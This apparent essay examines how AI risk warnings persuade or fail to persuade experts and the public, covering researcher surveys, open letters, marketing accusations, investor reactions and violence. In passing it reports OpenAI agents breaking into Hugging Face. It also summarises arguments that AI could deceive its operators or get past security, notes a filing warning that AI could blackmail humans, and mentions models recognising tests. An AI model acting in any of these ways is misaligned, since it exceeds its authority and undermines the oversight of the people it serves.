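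### What machine learning researchers liked in 2022

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022), published four weeks after ChatGPT's release, describes a small pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns. They showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. The researchers preferred texts aimed at people in their own field. These texts were mostly written by machine learning researchers and tended to be more technical and less philosophical.

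A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* was mildly surprised that work by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra did so badly and that "More Is Different", a series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, did so well. Steinhardt distinguishes two approaches to AI safety. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems and considers which will get worse. The philosophy approach starts from very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology, such as the paperclip maximiser.

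Researchers may have preferred the engineering texts because those texts claimed less. Someone can agree that today's models fail in surprising ways and still think it absurd that a future model could kill everyone. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, since a reader may already have agreed with the text.

### Four passages, 87 readers

Field's survey included a direct test of whether different texts change experts' minds. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The passages came from:

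- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which contains his sober argument about unconstrained variables
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies
- *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future
- a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it doesn't mention extinction or human-level AI

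After reading, people were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Reactions to the four passages were similar. Readers found Russell's the most plausible and convincing, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

Field suggests that experts have stable worldviews and may become defensive when a text challenges them. His experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With answers this varied, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Using each person's earlier answers would lower that figure, perhaps by half. But the average effect of fear appeals in the 2015 meta-analysis would be only a third of a point here, so Field could easily have missed an effect of that size.

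Russell's passage differs from Aschenbrenner's in much more than vividness, so even a clear win for Russell wouldn't have settled the matter. Some readers may have trusted him because he co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The written replies suggest that readers objected to both style and substance. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", while two others criticized extending a trend line into the future. Field selected these replies, so they can't show which objection was more common.

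A conversation may persuade an expert more than a written passage does, because the expert can raise an objection and get an answer. Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. According to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51 percent said five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This figure relies on the researchers' own accounts of what changed their minds, and there was no comparison group.

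### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field also asked experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself) | 63% | 21% |
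| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should do what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 8% |

(The paper's abstract states that only 21 percent had *heard of* instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that this was the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

Experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. He suggests that cartoonish versions of AI risk, such as the Terminator, reach even experts more easily than the technical work does.

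That is plausible, but the difference may have other causes. People who find the risk believable have more reason to read about it, so concern could lead to knowledge. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, and they were well informed and worried. Only about 26 people in the sample knew scalable oversight well, and about 4 of them thought we can always turn AI off. If 8 of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, 4 of the other 18 agreed, or 22 percent, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to 19.

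Most of the experts were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed with something close to what it predicts, that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Teaching experts the terminology might therefore change fewer minds than the table suggests.

Many of the sceptics still took the subject seriously. Of those surveyed, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have thought both. A more alarming message could easily confirm these respondents' view that people exaggerate, even though they already want someone to work on the problem.

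### What do experts say they disagree about?

If framing were the main obstacle, experts who reject warnings of extinction should often complain about science fiction or doomsday cults. We can check this with *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and the chain of reasoning behind it. The study then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones, including arguments by people who had never met, and looked for claims that couldn't both be true.

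The researchers call a disagreement a root if it doesn't depend on another disagreement. LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would give engineers time to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and rewriting themselves. LeCun compares AI safety to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable over decades, and Yampolskiy compares it to a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build. The researchers treat the quarrel over comparisons as a consequence of the different forecasts, so a better metaphor wouldn't resolve it.

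Across all the pairs, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. The researchers also grouped the optimists' arguments by how they worked, and few were about framing.

| Reason for doubting extinction from AI | Chains of reasoning |
|---|---|
| There is no believable near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
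| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | 8 |
| AI didn't evolve, so it has no drive to dominate | 6 |
| Other threats, such as nuclear weapons, matter more | 5 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear robots | 2 |
| The warnings come from clever men anxious about their status | 1 |
| The warnings resemble a religion | 1 |

The last three rows account for 4 of about 100 chains on the optimistic side. Pessimists drew on fiction at least as often. Four of their chains described machines turning on their makers, as in The Terminator or Frankenstein.

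An objection to an argument's framing can also include an objection to its substance. The investor Marc Andreessen called arguments about extinction religious speculation because he thought they were untestable and contradictory, since they required an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. On the same podcast, Yudkowsky described a specific turning point, when a system can deceive its operators or get past security, and the steps that might follow. Someone could compare the two arguments on their merits and ignore the word "religious".

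These counts show which reasons people give, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why. A guest who first dismissed the subject because it sounded silly would probably offer a more respectable reason in a three-hour interview. Many guests also weren't AI researchers. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but that check didn't cover the models' later classification of the disagreements.

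### One sentence and one request

Experts have also chosen frames when signing public statements. In May 2023, signatories of a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Their main request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

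| | 2023 statement | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Extinction | None, though the letter describes companies close to automating AI research |
| Who should act | Nobody in particular | The US government, with other countries |
| What they should do | Treat the risk as a priority | Develop ways to control the pace |

People who agreed on little else could easily sign the 2023 sentence because it gave no probability, date or mechanism. It was compatible with both Yudkowsky's squiggles and a terrorist with a pathogen. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* compares this strategy to how scientific bodies revise a text until no signatory has a major objection.

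But the word "priority" gave people an easy reason to refuse. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) found that the most common objection was that other priorities, especially climate change, were more important. It was mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed, or about 9 percent of the public. These people could reject the statement without thinking that extinction from AI was impossible or silly. They weren't AI experts, but five of the optimistic chains from the podcast included much the same point.

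The 2026 request doesn't include that comparison with other dangers. It was also easier to sign for someone who opposes a slowdown now, because developing tools to slow AI development doesn't commit anyone to using them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", and signatories didn't have to agree on when that would be. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

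The more specific wording gave people other reasons to refuse. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate research may see no need for the tools, and someone who distrusts Washington may not want it involved. People who want development to stop now may find the request too weak. News reports also made the request sound stronger than it was. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, a request that many people could reject even if they'd accept the actual one.

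Some employees supported the letter but didn't want their names on it. Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, 267 (24 percent) were anonymous. Signing by name seemed risky to them, though they may have feared their employers or the press more than ridicule from colleagues.

The letter also came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of faster development. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If experts disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, an incident like this could move some of them more than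 a reworded warning, because it gives them new evidence about what AI systems can do.

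## What happens when AI companies and activists use apocalyptic language?

When Sam Altman says AI companies may have to slow down, listeners have to guess why the head of one would say so. He may be frightened, but he may also want his product to sound powerful or hope for rules that hold back his competitors. What people learn from the warning depends partly on which motive they believe he has.

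The trailer for the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is full of apocalyptic warnings. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes one speaker who knows people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". The setting can change how people hear this statement without changing the risk it describes. A friend who said it late at night would be confiding a fear. In a trailer, it also helps to sell the film. If an AI executive said it to senators while asking them to let his company stay ahead of less careful rivals, they might hear a threat.

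### Is the warning an advertisement?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding security flaws. Only 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb, says it is about to drop it on you, and offers you a shelter for $100 million if it accepts you as a customer.

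Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. Soon afterwards, as Fast Company points out, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it. Either OpenAI copied the marketing or both companies had a real reason for caution.

The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) makes a broader version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, customers will assume it can handle their emails. He thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Proof that executives are sincere wouldn't refute him, because a sincere warning might still sell the product.

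An AI company can raise suspicion even when it appears to be confessing. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik calls Anthropic's manner "authority posing as confessional cosplay". He also objects that the name Mythos leads people to accept a story rather than check the evidence.

In July 2026, Anthropic also used frightening images in an advertisement, a 90-second film for Claude that included the question "Can AI be trusted?" and showed gravestones and burning homes. According to NDTV Profit's *Doomsday Or Safety?* (2026), many viewers thought it looked like the trailer for a disaster film, and Altman said he had taken it for satire. The complaints show that the film annoyed people online, but not whether it won or lost customers.

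### Do the people who warn believe it?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the more cynical charge that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, distract from present harms or win rules that shut out competitors. He points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 percent or higher.

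This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It doesn't show that they never exploit it, since Amodei could have believed something in 2013 that became useful to him in 2026. Alexander also overstates Geoffrey Hinton's independence. He says the AI pioneer wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn the public.

A warning is better evidence that the speaker is sincere when the speaker gives something up to make it. Suppose 100 researchers warn of extinction, 50 because they believe the warning and 50 because it makes their work sound important, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. Then 10 of the believers give up a fortune to make the warning, and so does one of the others, who wants to be famous. Of the 11 who gave up money, 10 are sincere, which is 91 percent, compared with 50 percent of the original 100.

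Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His resignation post, which received more than 115 million views, claimed that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at the company for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares.

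Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If talk of extinction advertises the whole industry, his post might have raised their value, though a slowdown could lower it. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His evidence is about what his colleagues believed and the pressure they were under, not specific misconduct.

In his post, as quoted in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but express fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but if he is right, they publicly understate their fears, while cynics suspect them of exaggerating.

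The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He seems unlikely to have said this to advertise a product. A sceptic could hold it against Hubinger that he kept his job, but Stanciuc thinks people like him are trapped, because they expect a less careful competitor to take over if they stop.

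Withholding a model is a weaker signal of sincerity than resigning. Anthropic gave up some sales of Mythos, but it may have gained prestige and eager customers in return. Even a great sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes the warning, as when members of doomsday cults give away their savings.

Companies also issue warnings for legal reasons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (2026) reports that Anthropic included existential risk in the documents for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A company has reason to list everything that could go wrong, so that investors can't complain later that it hid something. But a warning can also be used as an admission. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness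 as it Goes Public*, the groups quoted leading figures at all five companies acknowledging severe dangers.

### Who buys after a warning?

Apocalyptic warnings may have made the public more negative about AI. Fast Company reports that 57 percent of respondents to an NBC poll in March 2026 said the risks of AI weren't worth the potential benefits. But respondents also had other reasons to dislike AI, such as cheating and lost jobs, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the warnings. The randomised experiment by Hou and colleagues provides better evidence. Its "Doomsday" packet made readers more negative about AI's effect on society.

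People can still buy what they dislike. Fast Company notes that Quinnipiac polls found opinions of AI getting worse while more people used it.

Investors may respond differently from customers. Suppose someone is choosing between shares in an AI company and shares in a supermarket chain, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. In that case both investments are worthless, so the danger gives her no financial reason to prefer the supermarket. If the warning also persuades her that AI is extremely powerful, she may prefer the AI company. (This works only for extinction. A smaller disaster that led to lawsuits or a ban would hurt the AI company much more.)

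Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company raised more than $81 billion, a record for an IPO. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* reports that the price rose by more than 34 percent at first and then fell back. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) puts the gain over the IPO price at 17 percent. The warnings clearly didn't scare off investors, but they may not have attracted them either. Anthropic's models were improving quickly, which could also have drawn investors, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without Amodei's warnings.

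The investor Paul Kedrosky offered another explanation in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He compared the sale to "the last plane out of Saigon" and said nervous people were buying because they saw a last chance to make money before something worse happened.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complains in UA.News' *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's executives warn of extinction while presenting the same kind of system to investors as a competitive advantage. His complaint is more serious if the executives mean what they say.

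### Do "doomers" hide the benefits?

Some people in the industry think the warnings are bad for business. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that negative opinions of AI "do have consequences". In TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'*, he criticises both "Doomers", who he says have a very dark view of humanity, and people who promise a life of leisure in beach houses. He wants companies to explain how AI will benefit families and society.

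In August 2026, Altman similarly complained that the industry had talked about extinction and lost jobs but failed to explain AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). He has contributed to this himself, once telling a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

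Lehane and Altman have a point, because people can't decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what they might gain. Fast Company's examples include early cancer detection and protein structure prediction, which earned Google DeepMind researchers a Nobel Prize. But people hear about such benefits too, since Anthis and colleagues found far more topics about AI's uses and products than about catastrophe.

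Lehane's label also misdescribes many of the people he applies it to. Someone who wants to prevent human extinction may take a dark view of AI, or of the race between AI companies, including Lehane's, without thinking badly of humanity.

OpenAI's head of policy wants talk of extinction to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that such talk is marketing, at least to ordinary customers. If it reliably sold chatbots, the policy head would have less reason to object. Both the complaint and the charge could still be right if the same warning impresses investors and puts off voters.

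### Can a warning lead to violence?

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he also carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses and told security guards at OpenAI's headquarters that he wanted to burn it down and kill everyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a July court hearing in the case.

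Abrams reports that, before the attack, he told journalists from the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". She also describes a manifesto about humanity's coming destruction.

Abrams goes further, arguing that this mindset led him to attack. She says people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She cites the terrorist group Islamic State and the Zizians, a cult-like group that has been linked to six deaths and whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Altman also thought that "doomer" talk and Anthropic's comments about OpenAI hadn't helped. By 15 April, Fortune was reporting that the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI faced questions about the attack.

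The idea is plausible, but Abrams looks at what people who became violent believed, without comparing them with the much larger number who share the belief and harm nobody. In the Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans, or well over 100 million adults, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence. If the defence is right about the psychosis, Moreno-Gama might have been dangerous whatever he had heard about AI.

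Even a tiny effect on violence could matter. If warnings drove one listener in 20 million to violence, an audience of 100 million would include five attackers, too few for any survey to detect.

Even then, that wouldn't mean people should stop giving the warning. A true warning about an epidemic might lead someone to attack a laboratory, but keeping quiet could lead to many more deaths. The risk that a listener will turn violent can't alone decide whether to give a warning, but it is a reason to give it carefully, for instance without treating individual executives as targets. Campaigners can also explain that killing an executive would be wrong and wouldn't stop the other companies.

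Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks, but wants them to rely on "facts and not fear". An advertiser can follow that advice by leaving out the gravestones, but it is less helpful to Hubinger, whose honest estimate is frightening however calmly he gives it.

### What if the disaster doesn't come?

Lehane also complained that people in the industry had predicted extreme events that never happened. OpenAI gave critics an early example in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Serazio notes that the warnings of 2026 closely resemble those of an open letter from March 2023, after which investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

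Researchers disagree about how much false alarms damage trust in weather warnings. In a 2009 analysis of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had largely spared South Carolina, and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on decisions to evacuate.

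An experiment published in 2015 by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests a partial remedy. Participants decided whether to treat roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms didn't make them significantly more likely to follow the advice, but including the probability of freezing in the advice did.

If a forecaster gives a probability, listeners can also work out how much trust to lose in him if the disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster who gives extinction a 10 percent chance this decade is as likely to be right as a sceptic who gives it 0.1 percent. If the decade passes safely, her confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. If he had said 80 percent, it should fall to 17 percent. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is compatible with both a 10 percent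 and an 80 percent chance.

Unlike tornado warnings, predictions of extinction can't build up a record of success, because nobody would survive to record it. People can only check predictions about what would happen beforehand. Coxon told Mills that AI models recognising tests was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. That supports part of the argument, though a model that can recognise a test may not be able to kill anyone.

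Some of the newest warnings have short deadlines. The Business Times reports that in November 2026 Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. If people are still in charge at the end of 2027, many will probably remember only the deadline and forget that he wrote "might", just as they remembered only the title of *AI 2027*.
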